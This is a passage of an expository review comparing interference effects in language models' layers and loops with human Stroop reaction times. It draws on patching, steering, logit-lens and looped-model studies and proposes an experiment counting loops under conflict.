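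A different test would vary the stimulus-onset asynchrony by showing the word "Chicago" at various times before or after the question and measuring the delay in people's responses. In the Stroop task, the delay shrinks when the word appears well before the colour, and a good account of the conflict should reproduce that decline. An ordinary forward pass has no direct equivalent, because every word of the prompt enters before the first layer. Putting "Chicago" earlier in the prompt changes its position but doesn't give it a head start of several layers. To create that head start, researchers would have to change the model's internal state at a chosen layer.

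No study appears to have compared a language model's layers with human speed–accuracy curves or SOA effects. Hu and colleagues propose putting people under time pressure, or giving them a distracting second task, to see whether their answers resemble the predictions of earlier layers. The nearest result they cite is from image recognition, where Subramanian and colleagues (2025) found that a network with a modified architecture matched people responding under time pressure more closely.

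## Experiments that manipulate competing answers inside the network

To show that a competing answer causes interference, an experimenter has to add or remove it while keeping everything else the same. Stroop did this by comparing conflicting colour words with plain squares. With a language model, researchers can change the prompt, or change the network's state at a chosen layer and let the remaining layers run.

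### Redefining a familiar word

*Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets* (Wang, 2026) builds a counterpart of the Stroop task from words with temporary meanings. One prompt says that a glossary defines "doctor" as "forest" and asks for a word related to "doctor", using only the glossary. The correct answer, or target, is "forest", and the distractor is "hospital", which is related to the usual meaning of "doctor". The neutral prompt replaces "doctor" in both places with a word that has weak associations, such as "class", and keeps the same target and distractor.

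The score for a prompt $x$ is the log-odds of the target $t$ over the distractor $d$:

$$S(x) = \log P(t \mid x) - \log P(d \mid x).$$

Interference is the amount by which the conflict lowers this score, compared with an average over several neutral words $n$:

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}_n\big[S(x_{\text{neutral},n})\big] - S(x_{\text{conflict}}).$$

For the "doctor" item, the 2-billion-parameter model Gemma-2-2B-Instruct had an average score of 16.64 with six neutral words and 8.03 with "doctor", an interference of 8.61 nats (natural-logarithm units). "Forest" was about 17 million times as probable as "hospital" with the neutral words and still about 3,000 times as probable with "doctor", so the conflict did not come close to causing an error. The experiment did not measure time.

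A loss of 8.61 nats can correspond to almost no delay. If the two words' shares of their combined probability drive the accumulators of the 1990 Stroop model, both prompts reach the threshold in about 10 cycles, and the conflict adds less than a hundredth of a cycle. When the two words are closer in probability, a drop of just 2 nats, from 3 to 1, doubles the time. Interference in nats therefore can't be converted into milliseconds at a fixed rate.

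In the capitals questions, the tempting city may lead just because its name is more common. This design uses the same two answers in both conditions, so a general preference for one of them largely cancels out.

Wang tested 176 items in four phrasings on 11 open models. The models had 1 to 9 billion parameters, and some had been further trained as assistants. Mean interference ranged from 1.31 to 2.71 nats across the models, which means that conflict divided the target's odds by about 4 to 15. The effect varied with the kind of redefinition.

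| Redefinition | Example | Distractor | Mean interference (nats) | Extra interference per nat of prior preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite | "small" means "big" | tiny | 1.16 | 0.026 |
| Unrelated word | "doctor" means "forest" | hospital | 3.97 | 0.202 |
| Other sense or entity | "jaguar" means "car" | animal | 2.66 | 0.150 |
| Technical meaning | "thread" means "process" | sewing | 2.54 | 0.185 |

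The last column concerns the strength of the habit, which Wang measured by asking for a word related to "doctor" without giving a definition, then taking the log-odds of "hospital" over "forest". Across all items, each extra nat of this preference was associated with 0.114 nats more interference, after controlling for word frequency, phrasing, model size and other factors. For opposites, the relationship was too weak to distinguish from zero.

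If the model just added the definition's support for "forest" to its usual preference for "hospital", each extra nat of that preference should reduce the margin by a full nat. The slopes are only 0.150 to 0.202, which suggests that the definition removes 80 to 85 per cent of the old preference's influence, although noise in the measure of preference would also reduce the slopes. Similarly, the word pathway in the 1990 Stroop model contributes 2.16 to the output when attended and 0.50, or 23 per cent as much, when unattended. The similar percentages are probably a coincidence, but in both models the instruction weakens the habitual response without eliminating it.

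Wang considers opposites the closest match to the Stroop task, yet they produced the least interference. The familiar word may support both answers, since "small" is associated with both "big" and "tiny". Wang also points out that the model was asked for a synonym in these prompts and for a related word in the others, so the wording could explain part of the difference.

### An association test for closed models

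Outside researchers usually can't measure such margins in closed models, so they have to rely on the models' answers. *A Two-Stage Statistical Framework for Evaluating Associative Interference in Large Language Models* (Cohen and Kincaid, 2026) adapts the Implicit Association Test, in which people sort words into paired categories. People typically respond more slowly when a pairing, such as "female" with "career", goes against a common association.

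In the version for language models, the model sees one word and chooses between two pairings, such as "male and career" or "female and family". The choice is correct if the pairing contains the word's category. Other trials swap the pairings, and interference is how much the swap lowers the probability of a correct choice. The table gives interference in percentage points.

| Model | Gender and career | Gender and science |
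|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 8.6 | 2.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.7 | 0.2 |
| GPT-5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |

GPT-5's uncertainty intervals include zero in both domains. Claude's largest effect is only about seven words in a block of 80, with an interval of 2.6 to 17.3 points.

Competing answers could still have an effect inside GPT-5 despite its result. If a model sorts nearly every word correctly under both pairings, a smaller margin won't show up in its accuracy. The "doctor" item lost 8.61 nats and would still have counted as correct. Cohen and Kincaid suggest that training on socially sensitive topics may suppress these associations, but their design can't test this. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro also normally generate reasoning before they answer, which gives them many forward passes to apply the rule. The differences between models may therefore be weak evidence about what happens in a single pass.

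### Undoing the conflict by patching

Wang used activation patching on five models with 1 to 2 billion parameters to find where the conflict acts inside a network. The experiment included only items that redefined a word as its opposite and had already shown interference, between 14 and 32 per model. For each item, Wang copied activations from the neutral run into the conflict run at one layer. The patches covered the word being defined ("small"), the target in the definition ("big"), and the repeat of "small" in the question.

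With $M$ for the target's final logit minus the distractor's, the recovery is

$$R = \frac{M_{\text{patched}} - M_{\text{conflict}}}{M_{\text{neutral}} - M_{\text{conflict}}} .$$

A recovery of 0 means the patch changed nothing, and 1 means it restored the neutral margin. Patching all three words gave a mean recovery of 0.92 to 1.06 in the five models. Patching the best two at the same layer gave 0.59 to 0.89.

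The best pair was always the defined word and its repetition in the question. The two prompts differ only in these places, so patching both in an early layer is almost the same as editing the prompt. In three of the models, the chosen layer was only the second or third. The result for the base version of Gemma-2-2B is more informative because the patch worked at layer 12. Changing three earlier words at that depth could still undo the conflict, so much of the conflict's effect must reach the final position, where the model predicts the answer, in later layers.

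Wang then kept the other two patches and took the activation for the target word from a different item. Recovery fell in all 142 cases, and mean recovery was below zero in every model. In Gemma-2-2B, the original patch lowered the distractor's logit by 3.72 and raised the target's by 0.17. With the activation from another item, the distractor's logit fell by 6.02, but the target's fell by 8.04. Suppressing the familiar answer didn't help because the correct answer lost even more support.

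However, the replacement activation usually came from a different target word. Inserting it resembles changing the definition from "small means big" to "small means cold", so it isn't surprising that "big" loses support. Wang notes that showing the activation also links the target to the defined word would require a replacement from another item with the same target. The patching also can't explain why stronger habits interfere more, because it used the one kind of redefinition that did not show this relationship.

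### Steering an answer before a lens can read it

Patching can locate information that matters for the output, while the logit lens locates information in a format the output step can read. Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, found that the two can be far apart. The study covered 12 tasks and six models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. For each task, such as naming capitals, Nadaf took the average state at the end of 15 prompts with worked examples and subtracted the average for 15 prompts without examples. The difference $v$ is a function vector, and steering adds it to the state for a new prompt at one layer:

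$$h'_\ell = h_\ell + \alpha v .$$

In the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, adding the capitals vector at layer 4 made the model output the right capital in 88 per cent of cases. The average over eight phrasings was 66.5 per cent. Without steering, the capital's first token was among the logit lens's top ten candidates in at most 5.6 per cent of cases at any layer, and a tuned lens did no better.

The 82-point gap exaggerates the difference between steering and decoding. The 5.6 per cent comes from layer 32, the last, where the logit lens gives the model's own output. So the unsteered model rarely ranked the capital highly, and the lens did not miss an answer that the model was about to give. Nadaf also decoded steered runs and found the capital in at most 7.8 per cent of cases. But steering succeeded if the capital appeared anywhere in up to five generated tokens, while decoding succeeded only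 if the lens found it as the next token, so an answer such as "the city of Paris" would count only for steering.

The tuned lens in this study was also simplified. It rescales and shifts each number in the state separately, so it could not undo a rotation, which is one reason the logit lens can miss information. A small neural network trained to decode the states found the capital in 39.6 per cent of cases, compared with about 13 per cent for a control trained on shuffled answers. The trained decoder worked best at layer 2. How early and how often the answer can be read therefore depends on the decoder.

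Tasks on which both methods work give clearer evidence. For past tenses in the assistant version of Llama 3.1 8B, steering worked best at about layer 14 on average, while the logit lens first reached 10 per cent accuracy at layer 24. Steering therefore determined the model's output about ten layers before the lens could decode it. Because a network can determine an answer before the lens can decode it, a late crossing on the Illinois question is weak evidence that the network determined the answer, Springfield, late.

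The best layer for steering isn't necessarily where the network determines the answer either. The same vector works for every country, so it can't contain "Paris". Decoding the vector with the output matrix produced mostly meaningless tokens, even for tasks where steering was over 90 per cent accurate. Nadaf concludes that the vector works as an instruction. It resembles a task-demand unit in the 1990 Stroop model, which makes the colour pathway more sensitive without indicating which colour is present. An instruction probably works best in early layers because later layers still have to carry it out.

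The effect on later layers also differed between model families. In Llama and Gemma, steering barely changed the lens readings for tasks like naming capitals, but in the assistant version of Mistral 7B it raised the reading for object colours from 1.2 to 91.8 per cent. Colours are an easy case because a list of ten common colours nearly always includes the right one, so the lens may have detected only that the answer would be a colour, not which colour.

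### Whether harder questions use deeper layers

If extra layers worked like extra time, harder questions should need more layers. The evidence conflicts, partly because researchers measure depth in different ways.

Using a tuned lens, Gupta and colleagues found that easier tokens could be decoded in earlier layers, a pattern they call complexity-driven depth use. In Pythia-6.9B, words such as "the" first reached the top rank at around layer 5 on average, while nouns and verbs did so closer to layer 20. For factual answers of three tokens, the first token reached the top rank at around layer 27, the second at layer 20 and the third at layer 12. Early predictions of frequent words may be guesses, but guessing is a less likely explanation for the later tokens of a name, because the earlier tokens make them easy to predict, as "New York" does for "City".

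Csordás and colleagues looked for the same effect by replacing one token's state at one layer with an uninformative average and measuring how much the answer changed. If a model solved an arithmetic problem step by step through its layers, the numbers used in later steps should stay important until deeper layers than those used in earlier steps. In their Llama 3.1 8B example, all the numbers stayed important until about the middle of the network, regardless of step, which is consistent with their flat depth score.

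Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, compared everyday reasoning, school arithmetic and competition mathematics, and reached the same conclusion. In the 64-layer Qwen2.5-32B, the lens's top five tokens began to overlap substantially with the final top five at layer 61 for everyday reasoning, layer 59 for arithmetic and layer 60 for competition problems. The researchers acknowledge that their lens measures are somewhat unstable. By another of these measures, the change in one small model came at layer 20 for everyday reasoning, layer 1 for arithmetic and layer 24 for competition problems.

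The same network can produce both sets of results. Suppose each layer of a 40-layer model adds 0.1 to the log-odds of the right answer, which start at −1 for an easy question and −3 for a hard one.

| Question | Start | Right answer draws level | Final log-odds | Average layer, weighted by contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | −1 | layer 10 | +3 | 20.5 |
| Hard | −3 | layer 30 | +1 | 20.5 |

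A lens would show the hard answer emerging 20 layers later, but a measure of each layer's contribution would show no difference, because every layer does the same thing in both cases.

Gupta and colleagues compare individual tokens, while the other two groups compare averages over whole problems. If five tokens in a 50-token solution each need ten extra layers, the average rises by only one layer. The depth score also measures only a layer's effect on later tokens, so late layers could do more work on the current token without changing the score.

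*Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (Curth, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) avoids some of these problems by using short stories about family relations. In one story, Michael has a son called John, and John has a sister named Elizabeth. The model has to complete "Therefore, Elizabeth is Michael's" with a single token, "daughter". Adding relatives makes the problem harder in a controlled way.

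In most small models, the lens showed right answers emerging at the same layer for short and long chains. In some larger ones, including Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B, they emerged several layers earlier for short chains. Patching showed that the models generally began combining information from different words at earlier layers when the chains were longer. They therefore used more layers without finishing later, which fits the finding by Csordás and colleagues that computation doesn't shift to deeper layers. Training on the task strengthened the link between difficulty and depth, especially when the training did not preserve the model's general language ability.

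A late change in the top-ranked answer may also reflect formatting rather than the overcoming of a habit. In the reasoning model Phi-4-Reasoning, the right answer on the longest stories ranked first in up to 50 per cent of cases at intermediate layers but in only 10 per cent at the last layer, where it often lost to a blank line of underscores. Curth and colleagues suspect that the prompt lacked the format this model requires, so the late layers were probably determining how to present an answer.

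*Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* (2025) concludes from layer-removal experiments that the use of depth varies with the task, the measure and the model. But none of these studies manipulated conflict between answers. A longer family story requires more reasoning steps, whereas printing the word GREEN in another colour adds no steps to naming the ink. Even if longer chains of reasoning always used more layers, a tempting wrong answer might not increase the number used.

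### Competition in sequence or a sum

An early lead for the familiar answer may only reflect the order in which information arrives. Earlier research traced the competing answers to particular attention heads, which work in parallel within a layer and add their outputs to the residual stream. According to Wang, Yu and colleagues (2023), Ortu and colleagues (2024) and Jin and colleagues (2024) identified heads that promote memorised answers or answers given in the prompt. McDougall and colleagues (2024) described copy suppression, in which components lower the logit of a wrong token instead of raising the logit of the right one.

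The prompt's influence may generally appear later than the familiar answer. Curth and colleagues cite a study by Halawi and colleagues (2023) that gave models misleading examples. Accuracy peaked at intermediate layers and then declined, so the wrong answer overtook the right one. Accuracy changed in the opposite direction from the Illinois pattern, but the order is similar if the familiar answer was the correct one and the misleading examples took effect later.

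One answer can lead in earlier layers and another in later layers without the two interacting. Suppose a head at layer 15 adds 3 to Chicago's logit and another at layer 30 adds 5 to Springfield's. Ignoring normalisation, the log-odds of Springfield over Chicago are −3 from layer 15 and +2 from layer 30, so Springfield seems to overcome Chicago. If an experimenter removes the first head's contribution, Springfield's final lead grows from 2 to 5, but it still takes the lead at layer 30, so Chicago didn't delay it.

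If the answers inhibited each other, removing the distractor's support should also raise the target's logit. In Wang's experiments, when patches from the same item restored the margin, the distractor's logit fell by 3.1 to 11.1 in the five models, but the target's logit rose in only one model, by 0.17, and fell in the other four. The familiar word therefore seems to interfere mainly by supporting the distractor, not by suppressing the target. This evidence is only suggestive, because adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. A general drop in logits could therefore hide a relative gain for the target. The items were also opposites, and with opposites the familiar word may support both answers.

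Prior preference has only a small effect, so a simple sum can't be the whole explanation either. The definition seems to reduce how much the old association contributes, as attention does in the Stroop model. A network could make this reduction in its early layers and still add up the remaining support for each answer in later ones. That would fit Csordás and colleagues' evidence that layers in the second half contribute largely independently of one another.

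Researchers could separate these possibilities by giving Chicago the same small push at different layers and measuring how much of it remains at the end. In a pure sum, the whole push remains, whichever layer receives it. In the two-unit model of mutual inhibition, each further step multiplies the effect of a push on the difference between the answers by

$$1 - \tau(1-\beta),$$

where $\tau$ is the update rate and $\beta$ the strength of inhibition. With $\tau$ at 0.1, 12 per cent of the push remains after twenty steps if there is no inhibition, and 36 per cent if $\beta$ is 0.5. If $\beta$ is 1.5, the push grows to 2.7 times its original size.

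A transformer's layers may not follow any of these curves exactly, because each layer has its own weights. If an early push towards Chicago grew through the later layers and lowered Springfield's logit as a result, the two answers would be competing within the forward pass. If the push stayed the same size and didn't change Springfield's logit, the network would only be adding up support for each answer separately.

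## Networks whose processing takes a variable number of steps

An ordinary transformer passes every prompt through all of its layers, which do different jobs. Other networks repeat the same operation and can answer after more or fewer repetitions, so an experimenter can test whether a conflicting answer adds steps. Researchers have compared several image-recognition networks of this kind with human reaction times. Similar language models exist, but nobody seems to have tested whether conflict makes them take more steps.

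### Updating every block at once

In a standard residual network, each block runs only after the one below it has finished. In *Improving Anytime Prediction with Parallel Cascaded Networks and a Temporal-Difference Loss*, Iuzzolino, Mozer and Bengio (2021) describe a cascaded network whose blocks all update together on every time step, like the levels of McClelland's model. A block's own contribution reaches the blocks above only after a delay, but the skip connections, which carry the block's input past it unchanged, have no delay.

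When an image appears at step 1, only the first block has input, so the prediction depends on that block alone. At step 2, its output reaches all the higher blocks through the skip connections, and they start processing incomplete input. The third block can't finish before step 3, because its input keeps changing until step 2. The network in the experiments had eight blocks and an extra delay after its opening layer, so its output settled after nine updates.

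For finer timing, Iuzzolino and colleagues let each block pass on a running average of its output. If $z'_i(t)$ is what block $i$ computes at step $t$, the amount it passes on is

$$\bar z_i(t) = \alpha\,\bar z_i(t-1) + (1-\alpha)\,z'_i(t).$$

With $\alpha$ at 0.9, the value they used, this is the averaging rule of the 1990 Stroop model with $\tau$ at 0.1, applied to a block's output instead of a unit's input. The network then takes about 70 steps to settle and gives the same final answer as an ordinary residual network with the same weights. Changing $\alpha$ changes the number of steps but not the number of blocks, so time and depth are separate again.

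As with early exit, the network responds once the probability of its top class passes a threshold. To make the early responses useful, Iuzzolino and colleagues, in their main version, trained the network to predict at each step its own output at the next step. Only the last step has the true label as its target. This avoids penalising the network at step 1 for lacking an answer it can only compute by step 9.

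Networks trained this way responded fastest to typical images. The correlation between typicality and response speed rose from 0.14 under standard training to 0.35 on one measure of typicality, and from 0.33 to 0.49 on another. On a third measure, how consistently people label the image, the correlation was about the same under both kinds of training (0.15 and 0.14).

The new training also helped networks reach the right general category sooner. When their answer after two steps was the wrong specific class, it was in the right one of twenty broad groups 35 per cent of the time, compared with 5 per cent by chance. Networks with standard training needed eight steps to do as well. An early wrong answer can therefore be similar to the right one just because processing is incomplete. If a language model also narrowed down its answer in stages, it might reach "a city in Illinois" before "the capital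 of Illinois", and Chicago could be the top answer at that point without interfering with Springfield.

Iuzzolino and colleagues point out that their method would work for any network with skip connections, including transformers. A language model run as a cascade would end with its usual answer, but its early predictions might be poor without retraining.

### People under time pressure

*Benchmarking the speed–accuracy tradeoff in object recognition by humans and neural networks* (Subramanian, Price and colleagues, 2025) compared networks, including a cascaded one, with people who had to answer at a fixed time. The 148 participants sorted photographs into 16 categories and clicked an answer at a beep, which sounded 500, 900, 1,100, 1,300 or 1,500 ms after the picture appeared. Fixing the time prevents people from taking longer over harder pictures, which would mix up the effects of time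 and difficulty. Each network produced five successive outputs, which the researchers matched one to one with the deadlines.

The cascaded network came closest to the human curve of accuracy against time. It was also the only network type whose results across categories had a correlation above 0.5 with human results. A recurrent network, in which each layer also receives its own earlier output, did worst overall, although vision researchers often favour such networks as models of human object recognition.

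A serial version of the cascaded network, which takes each output after one more block has finished, fitted the human data nearly as well, so parallel updating doesn't explain this success. Unlike the other networks, both versions had the training that tolerates more error in early answers, and Subramanian and colleagues suggest that this training produced the gradual improvement. Depth can therefore stand in for time in a model of human accuracy, at least when training shapes the intermediate outputs for that purpose. Ordinary language models, by contrast, learn only from the prediction they make after the last layer.

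The fit was also incomplete. On pictures with noise or blur added, even the best networks' peak accuracy fell to as little as 20 per cent of what people achieve without time pressure, while people's peak never fell below 40 per cent. The pictures had no designated tempting wrong answer, so the experiment could not show whether the networks reproduce the dip in accuracy that conflicting flankers cause in people.

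### Reaction times from vision models

Another way to get a variable number of steps is to run a whole network repeatedly. Rafiei (2024) presented RTNet, a model of human reaction times. According to Subramanian and colleagues, it draws a random set of weights for each forward pass and adds the resulting evidence to a running total for each category until one total reaches a threshold. Each time step is therefore a complete pass rather than a layer. The totals work like the accumulators of the 1990 Stroop model, and the random weights allow the same image to produce different response times. In a digit-recognition task, RTNet accounted for human speed and accuracy better than the cascaded network.

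Goetschalckx, Govindarajan and colleagues (2023), in *Computing a human-like reaction time metric from stable recurrent vision models*, instead measured how long a recurrent network stays uncertain. They trained it for 40 steps per image and recorded its uncertainty $\epsilon(t)$ at each step. The simulated reaction time is the area under this curve:

$$\xi = \int_0^T \epsilon(t)\,dt .$$

In one task, the network had to determine whether two dots lay on the same object, and it was right 98 per cent of the time. Its activity spread outwards from the dots until it filled the object. When the researchers moved the dots further apart, $\xi$ increased, just as people's reaction times do. The network was trained without human reaction times, so this agreement came from the task and the network's design.

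The measure might not detect competition between two well-supported answers, though. The network's output represents a probability distribution over how likely each answer is, and the width of that distribution indicates the uncertainty. Its standard deviation is 0.22 when each of two answers has a parameter of 2, but only 0.05 when each has a parameter of 50, although the answers are equally likely in both cases. A network with strong evidence for both "red" and "green" could therefore count as nearly certain.

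A vision transformer also passed the generalisation test that Goetschalckx and colleagues used to choose their network. They excluded the transformer partly because such models have no dynamics over time from which to derive a reaction time.

### When time has a price

Butkus, Garzón Gupta and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Growing a Neural Network in Breadth, Depth, and Time*, trained recurrent networks with separate penalties for the number of channels, layers and time steps they used. A network could have up to six layers and five steps. It made a prediction at every step, and its final answer was an average of these predictions, with weights $w_t$ that depended on the image. The time used is

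$$T_{\text{used}} = \sum_t w_t\, t .$$

This number is low if a network relies mostly on its first two predictions. The time penalty encourages early answers unless later ones are enough better to outweigh it.

Across 10,000 images, the average time used by 100 such networks had a correlation of 0.299 with the median human reaction time. Difficulty explains only part of this correlation, which was still 0.258 after Butkus and colleagues controlled for how much people disagreed about the label, and 0.213 for the 3,565 images on which everyone agreed.

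Among the 60 per cent of images that people answered fastest, the correlation was only 0.150. Butkus and colleagues attribute the drop to the narrower range of reaction times, and a rough calculation supports this explanation. If the relationship were equally strong at all speeds, leaving out the slowest 40 per cent would lower the correlation to about 0.18. A correlation of 0.15 accounts for only about 2 per cent of the variation in rank among these images. Even these responses were slow compared with colour naming, because people had to find and click one of ten labels. Only 110 images had a median time below 1.2 seconds, and for those the correlation was close to zero.

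Difficulty also affects the networks differently from people. When a grey square covered 20 per cent of the image, accuracy fell from 87.2 to 67.7 per cent, but the time used rose only from 2.73 to 2.87 steps. In the Stroop task, people stay accurate and take longer. The network also could not have saved any processing time, because it always runs all five steps before weighting its predictions.

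### Looping a language model

A looped language model applies the same block of transformer layers repeatedly. Huginn, a 3.5-billion-parameter model by Geiping and colleagues (2025), works in four stages:

1. A few ordinary layers, called the prelude, turn the prompt into a set of vectors, $e$.
2. The program fills the state $s_0$ with random numbers.
3. The shared block combines the current state with $e$ to produce a new state, and repeats this as often as required.
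4. A few closing layers, called the coda, turn the last state into a next-token distribution.

The looped part follows the rule

$$s_{r+1} = F(s_r, e).$$

Every loop applies the same function $F$ and receives the prompt again, just as every cycle of the 1990 model receives the stimulus. Training uses a random number of loops, so the coda learns to make a sensible prediction from the state after few or many loops. Researchers can therefore track two answers from loop to loop using the model's own output layers, without a logit lens.

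The layers inside the block still do different jobs. Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026) found in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* that each loop often goes through stages similar to those of a whole ordinary transformer. The comparable unit of time is therefore a complete loop.

To find out when the processing of a token is finished, Huang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Looped Models Done Right*, measured how much its state changes from one loop to the next, relative to the size of the state:

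$$\rho_r = \frac{\lVert h_r - h_{r-1}\rVert}{\lVert h_{r-1}\rVert} .$$

They counted a token as converged from the loop at which this value fell below 2 per cent and stayed there. In Huginn, tokens converged at different depths, and later tokens sometimes converged before earlier ones. The correlation between a token's position and its convergence depth was only 0.14, so late convergence at the end of a prompt doesn't simply reflect the prompt's length.

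Small changes per loop can still add up. If each change is half the size of the one before, a state that has just changed by 2 per cent will change by about another 2 per cent in total. If each change is 0.9 times the one before, as in the cascade with $\tau$ at 0.1, the state will change by about another 18 per cent, which may be enough to reverse the order of two closely matched answers.

Logan (2026), in *Per-Token Fixed-Point Convergence in Depth-Recurrent Transformers*, instead measured changes in the output of a small model with 57 million parameters, trained with eight loops on average. Half the tokens had settled by about loop 6, but a third were still changing at loop 7, a tenth at loop 8 and one in a thousand at loop 16. White space settled first and content words last.

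Logan also tried ending the processing of each token once its output distribution had almost stopped changing. With this rule, tokens used an average of 4.94 loops, and the predictions were as good as those from eight loops for every token. The results come from one training run, and the program still ran every loop and ignored the unneeded ones. But unlike the time to decision, the rule uses only information available at that point, so a program could stop there.

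### Fixed points, cycles and drifting states

At a fixed point, another loop leaves the state unchanged. Blayney and colleagues looked for fixed points in four models by comparing each layer's state with its state after 128 loops. The states settled quickly in Huginn, Parcae, and a version of Llama that researchers had converted into a looped model, but kept drifting in Ouro, which has 1.4 billion parameters.

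The fixed points were usually cyclic. In a block of four layers, for example, once the state at the end of a loop matches the state at its start, every layer receives the same input on the next loop and produces the same output. The network then passes through the same four states on every loop, though those states may be far apart. A plot comparing neighbouring layers would show constant movement, so researchers have to compare the same layer across loops to see that the model has settled.

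Feeding the prompt in again helps to produce this stability. Blayney and colleagues explain why with a simplified equation that leaves out the nonlinear part of the block:

$$x_{t+1} = A\,x_t + B\,e .$$

If $x$ and $e$ are single numbers, $A$ is 0.9 and $B$ is 0.1, this is the running average of the 1990 model. Without the repeated input, $A$ is 1 and nothing pulls the state towards any particular value. In general, the state converges only if the spectral radius of $A$, the size of its largest eigenvalue, is below 1. The spectral radius was 0.48 in the converted Llama, so in this simplified version the distance from the fixed point would eventually shrink by about half per loop.

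In *BeNice! Closing Looping's Inference-Memory Gap via KV-Sharing*, Prairie, Ryan and colleagues (2026) trained models that differed only in whether the number of loops during training was random or fixed. The changes in the state shrank from loop to loop only in the models trained with a random number. Prairie and colleagues reason that a single set of weights can produce good predictions at many depths only if the state does not change much between them.

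A loop trained for a set number of steps may have no natural stopping point. Logan trained a smaller model with exactly four loops. Its prediction error (loss) was 1.97 after four loops, but 6.01 after one and 2.50 after sixteen. The training never required an answer after one loop, so stopping the model there would not produce a fast, less careful answer.

Fixed-depth training does not always have this effect. Huang and colleagues trained models with five loops and then ran them with 64. Perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rose by more than 25 per cent with ordinary training, but by at most 2 per cent when training adjusted the weights using only the last two loops. Researchers therefore need to check whether a particular model settles, rather than infer it from the training schedule alone.

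The training schedule also seems to set the time scale. Logan's models stopped improving after about four loops when trained with an average of four, and after about eight when trained with an average of eight. Two models are little evidence for a general rule, but if it holds, a loop, like a cycle in the Stroop simulations, has no fixed duration, and loop counts are comparable only within one model.

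### What each design provides

The table compares the designs on four of the requirements for a counterpart of reaction time.

| Design | Usable answer at each step | Comparable steps | Stops during processing | Varies with the same input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cascaded network | yes | yes | at a confidence threshold | only with added noise |
| RTNet | yes | yes, full passes | at an evidence threshold | yes, through random weights |
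| Recurrent network of Goetschalckx and colleagues | yes | yes | no | no randomness described |
| Recurrent network of Butkus and colleagues | yes | yes | no | yes, through internal noise |
| Looped model, random training depth | yes | yes, full loops | optional, when the output stops changing | yes, through the random starting state |
| Looped model, fixed training depth | mainly at the trained depth | same weights, but the state may drift | depends on the model | only with added noise |

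The random starting state may cause less variation than the last column suggests. *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* (2026) added noise to eight looped models. When the noise was four times the size of the starting state, models that read the prompt only once produced fragments or nonsense, but models that read it again in each loop kept working. This suggests that the final state of the models that reread the prompt depends mostly on the prompt, though the number of loops needed to reach it could still vary.

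The table omits competition because none of these experiments set a habitual answer against one that an instruction required. Content words may settle late in Logan's model even without a single strong competitor, because there are more plausible candidates or because the model needs more of the context.

Counting cycles until convergence can make conflict seem to speed a network up even when it delays the response. In the noise-free runs of the 1990 Stroop model with $\tau$ at 0.1, the conflicting word delays the response "red". But the difference in activation between "red" and "green" comes within 5 per cent of its final value after about 39 cycles for a plain red patch and only 23 for GREEN in red ink. The word's influence grows later than the colour's and cancels the last part of the growth in this difference, so the network settles sooner and the final difference is smaller.

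### Counting loops under conflict

No published study appears to have directly tested whether a looped language model needs more loops for conflict prompts than for matched neutral ones, and whether the prepotent answer leads in the early loops.

There is good evidence that text versions of the Stroop task affect ordinary language models. In *CogBattery* (2026), models' accuracy fell from 92.6 per cent on congruent items to 55.5 per cent on conflicting ones, while people's fell only from 97.6 to 92.5 per cent. On 37.6 per cent of conflicting items, the models answered with the word itself. But text versions lack the timing of the original task, so these results show only how often models fail to overcome the habit of answering with the word, not whether overcoming it takes longer. The extra interference was smaller in models with at least 27 billion parameters, so a small looped model such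 as Huginn, which has 3.5 billion, may make too many errors to leave enough correct answers for comparing loop counts.

Wang's matched prompts, which redefine either a familiar word or a neutral one, would suit the test. The neutral words should match the familiar ones in type and frequency, because Logan found that convergence depends on the kind of token.

After each loop $r$, the model's coda would give the log-odds $D_r$ of the correct answer over the habitual one. The number of loops would be the first $r$ at which $D_r$ reaches a preset threshold, counted only when the model answers correctly. Researchers should report convergence separately, because on a conflict prompt $D_r$ could stop changing early while it is still low, as happens in the Stroop simulation.

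The effect might be small, because in people a conflicting word lengthens colour-naming time by only about a sixth. For a token that settles after six loops, a proportional increase would be one loop. *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* reports that looped models reach their answers early, so they might resolve much of the conflict in the prelude or the first loop. Running each prompt from many random starting states would help detect an average difference of less than one loop.

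If conflict prompts needed more loops but the correct answer led from the start, the result would resemble the 1990 Stroop model, in which the wrong response slows the right one but never leads. If the habitual answer led first on individual prompts, and the correct one reached the threshold later than in the neutral condition, the result would be closer to the flanker findings. If the habitual answer led early but added no loops, that would be evidence against interference, defined as added processing time.

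A redefined familiar word might take extra loops because it is harder to process in ways unrelated to the habitual answer. To show that the habitual answer caused the extra loops, the researchers would also have to weaken its signal and see whether the correct answer then reached the threshold sooner. If the model rereads the prompt in each loop, they would have to weaken the signal every time, since the prompt could otherwise restore it.

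A technique from Huang and colleagues could help to locate the delay. To save memory, they let each new token use the final states of earlier tokens from its first loop onwards, instead of states that are still changing. This barely affects Huginn's accuracy on a set of school maths problems. In the conflict test, the model could then finish processing the prompt before starting on the answer. If conflict still added loops, the extra loops would come from choosing the answer, not from waiting for the redefined word's states to stop changing.
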